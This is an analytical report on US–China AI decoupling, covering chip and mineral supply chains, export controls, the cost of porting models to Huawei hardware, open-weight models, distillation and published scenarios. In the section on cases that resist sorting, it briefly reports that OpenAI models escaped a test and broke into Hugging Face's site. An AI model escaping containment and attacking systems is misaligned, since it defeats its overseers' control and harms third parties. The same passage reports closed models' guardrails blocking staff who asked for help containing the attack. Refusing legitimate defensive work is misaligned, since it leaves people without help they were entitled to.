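# US–China technology decoupling and the split into two AI ecosystems: scenarios, mechanisms and consequences

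## AI chips, critical minerals and how scenarios are used

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each relies on goods that the other, or the other's partners, can withhold. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted the sale of the most powerful ones to China. Chinese plants dominate the refining of minerals that electronics makers need, and since 2023 Beijing has required export licences for several of them. This process is usually called decoupling, in which governments reduce trade, investment and the exchange of knowledge between two economies to varying degrees. If it went far enough, it would leave two AI industries, each with its own chips, models and technical standards. Whether that could happen, and how soon, depends largely on which countries can make which goods.

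US official texts from late 2026 call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal departments to use those terms instead. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the old legal definition of AI. An official paper about SI therefore covers ordinary chatbots too, but researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes humans at nearly everything. Some agencies use both "AI" and "SI" on the same web page.

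### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of industry, known as the AI stack. Raw materials are at the bottom, followed by the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, the data centres that house them, the software that runs on the chips, the AI models, and applications such as chatbots and coding assistants. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, also includes electricity, telecoms networks and devices such as drones and robots. The United States looks far ahead if the stack covers only chips, cloud services and models, but China looks considerably stronger if it runs from minerals to robots.

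An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs data through it, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Using the finished model, for example to generate a chatbot's answer, is called inference. Training and inference both consist mainly of simple arithmetic that many processors can do in parallel. The processing power available for them, called compute, limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve.

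The number of chips used to train leading AI models has grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Leading projects now use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and chips and computing time account for more than half of the leading AI companies' spending, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. IAPS also cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A country that cannot buy the best chips can therefore still use more chips or train for longer, though both require more money and electricity.

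### How an AI chip is made

To design an AI chip, engineers decide what the circuit should do, then use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout of transistors and wires. This takes a year or more for a leading chip. Nvidia is the best-known designer, and its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei also design their own. Huawei's Ascend series made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

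Most of these companies own no chip factory. They send the layout to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry coats a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical. It shines ultraviolet light onto the wafer through a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit. It then develops the coating, much like photographic film, which leaves gaps, and etches away the material under them. It repeats this for each layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring between them, in a sequence of hundreds of steps. A contaminant at any point can ruin a chip, so foundries watch their yield, the share of chips without defects.

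Lithography, the printing step, determines how small a chip's features can be. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that use it. Chinese foundries cannot buy them, so they use older machines that rely on deep ultraviolet light and print a single fine layer in several passes. This works, but Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that it severely lowers the yield and raises the cost of each chip.

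Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and nearly every AI chip outside Huawei's separate supply chain passes through it. The industry labels each generation of chipmaking process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. Current leading AI chips use processes of 3 to 5 nanometres, while Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, have built some capacity at 7. Rhodium Group puts TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres at more than 11 times that Chinese capacity. This ratio somewhat overstates TSMC's advantage, because its plants also make phone and computer processors for the whole world, while the Chinese lines make almost only chips for Huawei phones and AI.

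A fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so memory makers stack memory chips and run wires vertically through the stack. The result, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. China's candidate, ChangXin Memory Technologies, planned to begin mass production of one type of HBM in 2026 but has yet to prove that it can.

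The last stage is packaging. For an AI chip this means mounting the processor and its memory stacks close together on a shared base, with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. TSMC's technique is called CoWoS, and in Nvidia's H100 it puts the processor alongside six stacks of HBM.

A shortage at any of these stages can delay all the others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Memory and packaging were the scarce inputs that year, even though processors get most of the attention. Which of the two was scarcer changed within months, as packaging eased over the course of 2025 while memory tightened, according to Epoch AI.

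### Where the minerals come in

An AI processor is mostly silicon. Gallium, germanium and the rare earths are used mainly in the equipment that powers, connects and makes it.

Gallium compounds handle light and electricity better than silicon does for some purposes. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS), lists laser diodes and integrated circuits among the metal's uses. Gallium nitride power devices help supply electricity inside data centres, according to *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Germanium is used in the United States mainly in the glass of optical fibre, and a rack of AI processors can take dozens of times more fibre than a conventional server rack. Chipmakers also use a germanium gas in some processes, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). The rare earths are a family of 17 metals. The most important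 here are neodymium and praseodymium, which are used to make strong permanent magnets, often with a little dysprosium or terbium added. Chipmaking tools contain such magnets, as do the hard disks that USGS counts among the parts of a data centre.

World output of raw gallium in 2025 was only about 900 tonnes, and the United States spent around $15 million on imports of the metal, less than the price of 500 high-end AI chips at $34,000 each. But a buyer who cannot get gallium may have to stop a production line worth far more than the metal.

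The difficulty in producing rare earths lies in refining them after they are mined. The 17 elements are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long series of steps. Other plants then turn the separated oxides into metal, the metal into alloy and the alloy into magnets. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), in 2024 China accounted for 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91% of the refining and 94% of magnet production. The United States has a working rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, but Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, found no fully commercial plant in the country that could separate or refine yttrium, one of the elements in the mine's ore. The United States also mines zinc ore containing germanium in Alaska, and a refinery in Canada, a US ally, recovers some of the germanium.

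Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. A refinery needs extra equipment to recover it, and China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium because its refineries do this on a large scale and almost no others do. Geology explains much less, since China's share of world mineral reserves is far below its share of output, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, and a few have begun. IEA reports that rare-earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

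### The legal tools

Governments usually start controlling an export by requiring a licence. They publish a list of goods, defined mostly by technical specification, and exporters need permission to send those goods to certain countries. Officials can approve an application, attach conditions or refuse it. If they announce that they will refuse nearly all applications, the licence requirement amounts to a ban. The Commerce Department runs the licensing system in the United States, and the Ministry of Commerce runs China's.

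The US also restricts sales to particular buyers. Suppliers need a licence to sell goods covered by US export law to the foreign companies and institutions on the Commerce Department's Entity List, often including goods that unlisted Chinese customers can buy freely. In 2022 the department listed Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of storage chips. The company suffered badly but recovered, and by early 2026 it held 13% of the world market for its main product, by Rhodium Group's count.

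The United States also claims control over some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, certain products made with American technology, software or machinery are subject to US licensing even if they never enter the United States. The rule reaches very far because almost all advanced chip plants use some American tools. The first Trump administration used it to stop the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei. Under a related provision, a foreign-made product bound for China ordinarily falls under US jurisdiction when controlled American content exceeds a quarter of its value.

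China now makes a similar claim. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that companies anywhere would need a Chinese licence to trade certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, with a threshold of only 0.1%. The rule also covered goods that foreign firms made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Beijing suspended the rule the following month as part of a trade truce that the two governments have since extended. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule in every case, but thinks that threatening to enforce it against chosen targets might be enough. The same is largely true of the American version. Foreign companies obey either government mainly because they fear losing something they cannot easily replace, such as American chipmaking equipment or Chinese magnets.

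### What a scenario is

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future. Analysts fix a few assumptions, for instance that Washington tightens its chip rules and Beijing cuts off magnets in reply, and then work out what else would have to be true, such as who builds new refineries, which chips Indonesia buys and whether researchers still travel. Unlike a forecast, a scenario does not include an estimate of how likely it is. Analysts normally write several scenarios that cannot all come true, and planners use the set to test decisions. For example, a refinery that would pay for itself in four very different scenarios is a safer investment than one that would do so only in the most favorable scenario.

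Readers often mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction, but the details that make it vivid also make it less likely. If a scenario requires five independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33% (0.8⁵).

Many authors build their scenarios from two uncertainties, drawn as crossing axes, so that each of the four quadrants is one scenario. They choose uncertainties that are hard to predict and would change many other things. Relations between great powers meet both conditions, so they are often chosen. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) sorts the US–China contest in AI into seven dimensions and treats government policy as the one that shapes the other six, from the hardware a company can buy to the flow of capital. That policy is also hard to predict. Washington tightened its chip rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to a chip that Nvidia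 sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them before the end of the year.

Scenario writers also choose the end points, and their choice tends to follow their purpose. A Rhodium Group study that argues for a coalition of the United States and its partners contrasts a "winning" future in 2035 with a "game over" one, both judged from the standpoint of those countries. A planner in Beijing or Jakarta would presumably label these futures differently.

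An axis that runs from friendly to hostile also combines several relationships into one measure. Two governments could stop trading advanced chips but keep trading older ones, or fight over magnet supplies while their officials exchange warnings about AI accidents. A scenario that only places them at the "hostile" end doesn't specify how much of the AI stack has split.

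## What counts as a split between two AI ecosystems

Decoupling, bifurcation, fragmentation and de-risking are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably for economies that are separating. A government can do a great deal of one without getting any closer to another.

Decoupling is a process that can move faster in some areas than in others. In a 2025 post for the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, two doctoral students divide it into less joint research, less dependence on the other country's inputs, and diverging technical paths. They also explain why trade figures can mislead. Samsung assembles phones in Vietnam, but some of the components still come from China, so a buyer who switches from Chinese to Vietnamese phones may depend on China almost as much as before.

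Bifurcation is an end state in which two AI stacks each work without the other and their products do not readily work together. Consumer apps came close to this years ago, although the phones they run on did not bifurcate at all. Most people in China use WeChat and Baidu, most Americans use neither, and this causes few problems.

Fragmentation means more than two blocs. The European Union backs its own model developer, Mistral, and plans to put €200 billion into AI, according to the consultancy BCG. India works with the United States on infrastructure, the EU on governance and the United Arab Emirates on compute. Many such "sovereign" projects still run on American chips. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, for instance, has built its plans around a partnership with Nvidia. Such a country has its own data centres and perhaps its own models, but whoever controls its chip supply can still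 stop it from expanding.

De-risking is narrower than any of these. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularised the word in 2023 for a policy of removing a few dangerous dependencies and leaving the rest of trade alone. A magnet buyer who signs up a second supplier in Malaysia but still gets most magnets from China has de-risked. Unlike decoupling, de-risking is meant to prepare for a fall in trade rather than cause one. Because both start with building a second factory, outsiders have trouble telling them apart.

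### Three tests for each layer

Whether AI has split depends on the layer of the stack. The answer for gallium differs from the answer for chatbots, so it is more useful to apply three tests to each layer separately than to ask about AI as a whole.

- **Independence.** If all supplies from the other side stopped tomorrow, could this layer keep running and growing once the stockpiles ran out?
- **Crossover.** Can one side's product work inside the other side's systems?
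- **Replacement time.** How long would a side that lost access need to build a substitute of similar quality?

A layer has split if both sides are independent and products no longer cross between them. If both sides are independent but products still cross, the result is ordinary competition, as between Japanese and German car makers. If products have stopped crossing but one side still needs them, the result is a blockade, and replacement time measures how long the harm will last.

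Crossover can fail because of engineering barriers, which take months of work to remove, or legal ones, which can appear overnight. In June 2026, for example, the US government directed the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to a model it had released only days earlier. Anthropic ended up suspending access for everyone, even though the software had not changed.

### Rhodium's index

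Rhodium Group has made the most systematic attempt to score the layers. For each product, it in effect multiplies a bloc's share of world supply by four to get a score from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant), so 98% of the market for ion implantation tools becomes 3.9. It averages the products into sublayers and the sublayers into layers. For a few layers, it also includes the size of the home market or a measure of technical capability. Its American bloc includes the rest of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

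| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Digital applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The semiconductor row matters most for defining a split. The United States alone scores barely above China, and nearly all of the Western lead comes from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Any chip layer that could separate from China's would therefore belong to a coalition rather than to the United States alone.

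The index has two weaknesses as a measure of independence. First, its averages hide chokepoints. Rhodium Group counts ten kinds of chipmaking tool, so a bloc that made the world's entire supply of nine kinds but no lithography machines would score 3.6 out of 4, yet could not print a chip. Second, the index measures share of supply, which differs from self-sufficiency. China scores 0.8 for digital applications because few foreigners use its apps, but Chinese users would hardly notice if American apps vanished. The tie in AI models also comes partly from counting downloads of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. China leads in those downloads but trails in capability.

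### Materials and chips

The American side fails the independence test in materials, the bottom layer of the stack. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average. Crossover is complete, because gallium of a given purity works the same wherever it comes from. Any split in materials would therefore have to be legal rather than technical, and it would hurt the American side much more than the Chinese side.

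China is the side that fails on chips. Foreign companies still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, and Chinese plants need them for repairs and spare parts as well as new machines. But since mid-2024, sales by China's five largest equipment makers have grown about 36% a year, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China have shrunk about 3% a year. China's main gap is still lithography, where even in Rhodium Group's worst scenario for the United States, it doesn't reach the level of extreme ultraviolet machines until about 2035.

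The American side doesn't need Chinese AI processors, but it needs Chinese magnets to build chipmaking tools, and it buys many of the simple, older chips that manage power and read sensors. China made 40% of the world's supply of these older chips in 2025. Each side could therefore damage the other's chip industry but would struggle to run its own without the other's supplies.

Washington now limits which chips Nvidia can sell to China, and Beijing also limits which chips Chinese companies can use. BCG reports that Chinese authorities have not let ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, deploy high-end chips that Washington had cleared for export, and that they require state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Domestic suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share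 tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

### CUDA, CANN and what it takes to move a model

Rhodium's index has no row for the software that makes AI chips usable, though that software is the best place to look for a true technical split.

Most AI developers write in PyTorch rather than writing instructions for a chip directly. PyTorch is an open-source framework that began at Meta and offers ready-made operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Each operation calls a kernel, a small routine written for one family of chips. Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels is CUDA, which it has been building since 2007. Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). An adapter called torch_npu sends PyTorch's operations to CANN's kernels instead of Nvidia's. Huawei also supports ONNX, an open format for exchanging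 models, so that models trained on other hardware can run efficiently on Ascend, as ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains.

The model's parameters are only numbers and are easy to move, but the code around them needs work. An engineer has to find the operations that CANN lacks or handles badly, replace any kernels the original developers wrote by hand for Nvidia, work out again how to divide the model among chips, and check that the results still match. The engineer then has to tune the program, because a correct program can still be very slow.

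Getting a model to run on Ascend chips can take a surprising amount of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes setting up two systems on a machine with 16 of these chips, one that graded other chatbots' answers and one that answered questions about images. Both used a model from DeepSeek's V4 family, which DeepSeek had optimised for Ascend, but Yu still had to patch the source code in twelve places and switch off several features meant to increase speed. The worst bug corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, because a step that passed data from one group of chips to the next merged values that should have stayed separate. The chips also sometimes failed under load with cryptic error codes, so Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

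Both systems eventually worked, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores. Yu deliberately chose difficult models, used a single machine and did not time the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so the study is good evidence that switching ecosystems is possible but laborious, though it gives little indication of how much speed is lost.

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured training speed after moving four programs from Nvidia's H100 to Huawei's Ascend 910C. The first working versions took 2.8 times as long on average. Hardware explains only part of this, because the 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, which would account for a ratio of about 1.3.

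Much of the rest comes from the compiler, as a fifth program in the study shows. It trained a small language model in 128 seconds on eight H100s and in 563 seconds on eight Ascend chips, a ratio of 4.4. But the H100s used a compiler, which merges many small operations into fewer large ones, and the Ascend chips ran without one because their compiler failed to produce a working program. With the compiler off, the H100s took 338 seconds, and the ratio fell to 1.7.

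Chen and colleagues then had AI agents do the tuning. The agents studied what the compiler had done on the Nvidia chips and looked for ways to do the same on Huawei's. Within eight hours per program, the average ratio for the four programs fell from 2.8 to 1.5. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model, and they needed a run on Nvidia chips to copy from. None of the jobs used more than eight chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands, and communication between that many chips brings its own problems. Still, the agents did work in a few hours that used to need a specialist. In *AscendCraft* (2026), another system for writing Ascend code with AI, 90.4% of the kernels gave correct results and 46.2% ran at least as fast as uncompiled PyTorch.

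Switching to domestic chips is still expensive for a large company. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate that moving an established project to Ascend adds at least 50% to its time and cost. That is one person's guess, but it fits the other evidence and helps explain why Chinese labs have moved slowly. According to Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026), they began with inference, which is easier, and a growing number are now trying the earlier phases of training on domestic chips.

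Huawei is trying to make the difference smaller. *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company's stated goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model. The hardware site Wccftech describes a new version of CANN that organises work on the chip much as CUDA does. It also quotes a Reuters report that Chinese technology firms planned to use Huawei's 950PR chip more widely, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. Huawei has good reason to imitate Nvidia because it wants to win Nvidia's customers. Chip software therefore passes the crossover test with some difficulty, and that difficulty was decreasing in 2026.

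### Cloud, models and applications

Cloud computing has split further than most layers for ordinary customers. Domestic companies dominate the market in each country, and BCG puts foreign companies' share at close to zero. But Chinese developers still rent compute abroad to make up part of their shortfall. As of April 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Rhodium Group. If Chinese developers lost those rentals, they would have to wait for Chinese factories to make enough chips, so the replacement time for cloud is the same as for chips. Hardly any compute is supplied in the other direction. Huawei reportedly looked for partners to take small numbers of Ascend chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, but the plans fell through under American pressure.

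Closed AI models are close to a split between the United States and China, but open models are not. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay to send it questions. The leading American closed models are mostly unavailable in China, and Chinese services face growing suspicion in the United States. This separation comes entirely from law and company policy.

Open-weight models regularly cross between the two countries in both directions. In 2025, Chinese models were downloaded more than 2 billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They made up 41% of all downloads, compared with 31% for American models. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) also found that software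 developers in each country adopted the other's open models, and that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese models in their papers at broadly similar rates.

US patents were the exception, often mentioning American models such as Llama and ChatGPT but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but prefer not to say so in a legal document. That seems likely, though their data cannot distinguish companies that use the models without disclosing it from companies that don't use them.

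Users can replace a model quickly in this layer. Many companies already run several models side by side and can send a task to a different one by changing a setting. Building a leading model from nothing is slow.

Applications come closest to a real split. ChatGPT had almost 995 million monthly users on its app in June 2026 and ByteDance's Doubao had 324 million, mostly in different countries. TikTok is the main exception to this division. Apple works with Alibaba on AI features for iPhones in China and with OpenAI elsewhere. This split has almost nothing to do with engineering. The Internet Governance Project post points out that AI applications do not need the universal compatibility that operating systems and network protocols need, so there may be no AI equivalent of Windows for one side to control. A program that exchanges text with one model can usually do the same with another.

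### Three cases that resist sorting

Some American companies use Chinese models. Perplexity, an AI search company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, before that, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends its engineers' requests to Chinese open-weight models by default, and this and other measures nearly halved its AI spending. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's site, Hugging Face's staff first asked closed commercial models for help, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the request. The staff then contained the attack using GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which they ran on their own machines.

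These are clear cases of crossover, but they involve little dependence. Beijing cannot switch off a copy of GLM on a server in New York, but it could block the release of the next version, which would leave American users with an older or more expensive model.

A Chinese lab that trains on rented Nvidia chips is in a weaker position because it has not left the American stack. It might rent a data centre in Southeast Asia, which US export controls did not prevent as of August 2026, train a model there and copy the finished file home. That model would usually be described as Chinese and would still work if the lab lost access to the chips, but the lab might not be able to train its next one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models already used 800 billion parameters at a time and that Chinese developers, stuck at tens of billions,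 lacked the compute to train anything similar.

The hardest case is distillation, in which a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities by experiment. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed US official said in the Reuters article that Washington considers distillation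 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had already questioned the charge in May in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. Ding notes that loosely worded rules against distillation could hurt American developers, and that Anthropic, which made the complaint, had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Both points may be fair, but the objection is weak because neither addresses how much Chinese models derive from American ones.

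Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much Chinese AI progress depends on American inputs. Rhodium Group says this is hard to judge without better records of who rents the chips and who queries the models. One test would be to block distillation and see whether China's lag, which has ranged from three to fourteen months since 2023, gets longer. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because a shortage of compute would also lengthen the lag. It seems clear that a lab relying on distillation needs a new teacher model for each generation, although the models it has already distilled keep working if it loses access to the teacher.

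### Where each side of the argument is right

BCG argued in mid-2026 that the American and Chinese stacks are "increasingly incompatible" and that companies may soon have to choose one entire stack or the other. Its evidence is strongest inside the two countries, where it is largely right. Law and politics already separate clouds, closed models and most applications there, and both governments are trying to separate the chips too. Pressure on other countries is also growing. According to a commentary in Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured Singapore in May 2026 that joining Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains, did not require it to choose between the two powers. By August, Singapore had received a letter instructing it to choose.

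The word "incompatible" implies more than that, though. BCG expects each side to fit its models to its own hardware until switching between them becomes expensive. This is the weakest part of its case. According to Wccftech, DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, yet Nvidia had the model running on its own newest chips on the day of release. BCG may be right that moving from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN would require rewriting most production code, but AI agents have become good at rewriting code.

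Ding takes nearly the opposite view, calling the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese stack "fanciful at best". This describes models and software in 2026 well. Yu ran a Chinese model on Chinese chips but still used PyTorch and vLLM, two open-source projects that began in the United States. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says China's AI industry cannot guarantee its own future access to the global open-source community. Ding is also right about the lower layers of the stack, at least on the American side, since an "all-American" AI chip is made in Taiwan with Korean memory.

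But Ding's examples show only that the stacks are mixed, not that they have to be. Perplexity could drop Kimi at any time. The objection also applies more strongly to the United States than to China. Rhodium Group judges China to be the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack, so an all-American stack is hardly realistic, while an all-Chinese one is a distant goal.

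The Caixin commentary addresses a better question than BCG or Ding does, which is where a break could hold. It argues that hardware can split because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, but that models cannot because nobody can recall a published model and distillation leaves almost no trace. This answer fits the three tests better than BCG's account or Ding's, though the hardware claim needs a qualification. A government can order a break in chips at any time, but for years the Chinese side would lack tools and the other side would lack magnets. The break would therefore hold as a blockade long before the two sides had separate working industries.

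The commentary is too confident about models. Published weights remain available indefinitely, but the field moves so fast that a two-year-old model is obsolete. Crossover therefore depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish new ones. They are under pressure to earn money, some have already moved to stricter licences for large commercial users, and Rhodium Group thinks Beijing may grow less keen on open release as models become more dangerous. If the labs stopped publishing, much of the crossover between the two stacks would end within a few model generations, even without new trade restrictions.

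## How published scenarios describe a divided AI world

Several organisations have described what might follow a break between the American and Chinese AI industries. They disagree about what would cause it and how much harm it would do, and two would welcome something close to it.

Two of the scenario sets cover the whole world economy. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for the US government, describes five possible worlds in *Global Trends 2040* (2021). One is the fragmented world of Separate Silos. In another, Competitive Coexistence, the United States and China trade heavily again but still compete for influence and technological dominance. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) extends only to 2030 and is written for business strategists.

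AI companies have written scenarios too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contrasts a large American lead with a close race. OpenAI's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, published in the company's newsletter, *The Prompt*, around January 2026, describes four futures. Sam Brannen, of OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, signed it.

The remaining two sets of scenarios come from researchers. Rhodium Group ends its study of the AI stack with its "winning" and "game over" futures for 2035. Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN research institute, sets out five futures for the AI industry in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). He is the only one of these authors to give probabilities.

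| Source | Published | Horizon | What varies | What causes division | What follows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | 2021 | 2040 | Long-term trends and how people respond; no fixed axes | Job losses, trade disputes, security fears | Several blocs, higher prices, less innovation | None |
| World Economic Forum | December 2025 | 2030 | Geopolitical stability; speed of technology adoption | Repeated crises and US–China rivalry | Less trade, high inflation, slow adoption | None |
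| OpenAI | About January 2026 | About 2028 | Compute; adoption of AI | Countries choose different suppliers | Chinese AI gains world market share | None |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 2028 | How tightly Washington guards chips and models | Tighter US controls | US lead of 12 to 24 months | None |
| Matsuoka | July 2026 | 2030 | Growth in AI use, prices of top models, memory costs | Export controls on open-weight models | Western closed models in one zone, Chinese open ones elsewhere | 12% |
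| Rhodium Group | Mid-2026 | 2035 | Whether the US and its partners cooperate | A coalition that keeps China out of sensitive networks | A large market without China | None |

### Drift, crisis or decision

AI plays little part in causing the split in *Separate Silos*, a scenario by the National Intelligence Council. The scenario starts with decades of job losses, bitter trade disputes, and diseases and terrorist threats that cross borders. By the early 2030s governments respond with trade barriers, despite costs so high that many economists had thought separation impossible. Commerce moves online, and repeated data breaches lead one state after another to close off its network. By 2040 only the United States and a few close allies keep something like an open internet. Blocs form around the EU, Russia and India as well as the United States and China, so the scenario describes fragmentation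 more than bifurcation. AI appears mainly as one of the technologies that sustain the blocs, along with 3D printing and new sources of energy.

The World Economic Forum's scenarios centre on the US–China rivalry. In Geotech Spheres, the most closed of them, repeated crises, proxy conflicts and cyber threats lead governments to restrict access to key technologies and trade mainly with their closest allies. The scenarios vary along two axes, geopolitical stability and technology adoption, which match the top answers in the Forum's small survey of corporate strategists. Of the 25 who responded, 72% chose the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies as among the trends that would most affect multinational companies, and 52% chose geoeconomic fragmentation.

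In Matsuoka's scenario, which has the most specific trigger, a government extends export controls to open-weight models. Washington could do this to block Chinese models, or Beijing could do it to stop them from leaving China. Either move would disrupt a lot of business, because by mid-2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 60% of the traffic on neutral routers, services that pass each customer's request to one of many competing models. Routers probably attract customers who care about price, so the share across the whole market may well be lower. A Western ban would push that traffic onto Western models, whose owners could then charge more. Most other countries would settle on Chinese models. In countries that could run open models on their own machines, such as Japan, those machines would become much more valuable.

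Matsuoka thinks a Western government would be as likely to act defensively as offensively. The precedent is telecoms, where Huawei sold cheap equipment that met international standards to much of the world before Western governments reacted, at great expense. If AI followed the same course, a ban would come only after Chinese models had spread widely, when it would disrupt the most customers.

In Anthropic's first scenario, separation is a deliberate policy. Washington stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese access to data centres abroad, tightens controls on chipmaking tools and their servicing, and deters distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Chinese companies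 also sell cheap data centres across the developing world. They can export their own older chips because they serve customers at home with American chips bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

Rhodium Group's "winning" future also depends on policy, in this case set by a coalition. The United States and its partners recognize that AI can break into critical systems without human help and that they all depend on Chinese minerals. They keep Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks, clouds and devices, divide production among themselves, and agree on tariffs that rise automatically if Beijing cuts off critical inputs. In the "game over" future, Washington assumes that its partners will give up some sovereignty for American technology. The partners instead build expensive national systems and quietly fill the gaps with Chinese parts. Meanwhile, Beijing uses threats over minerals to get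 chip controls rolled back.

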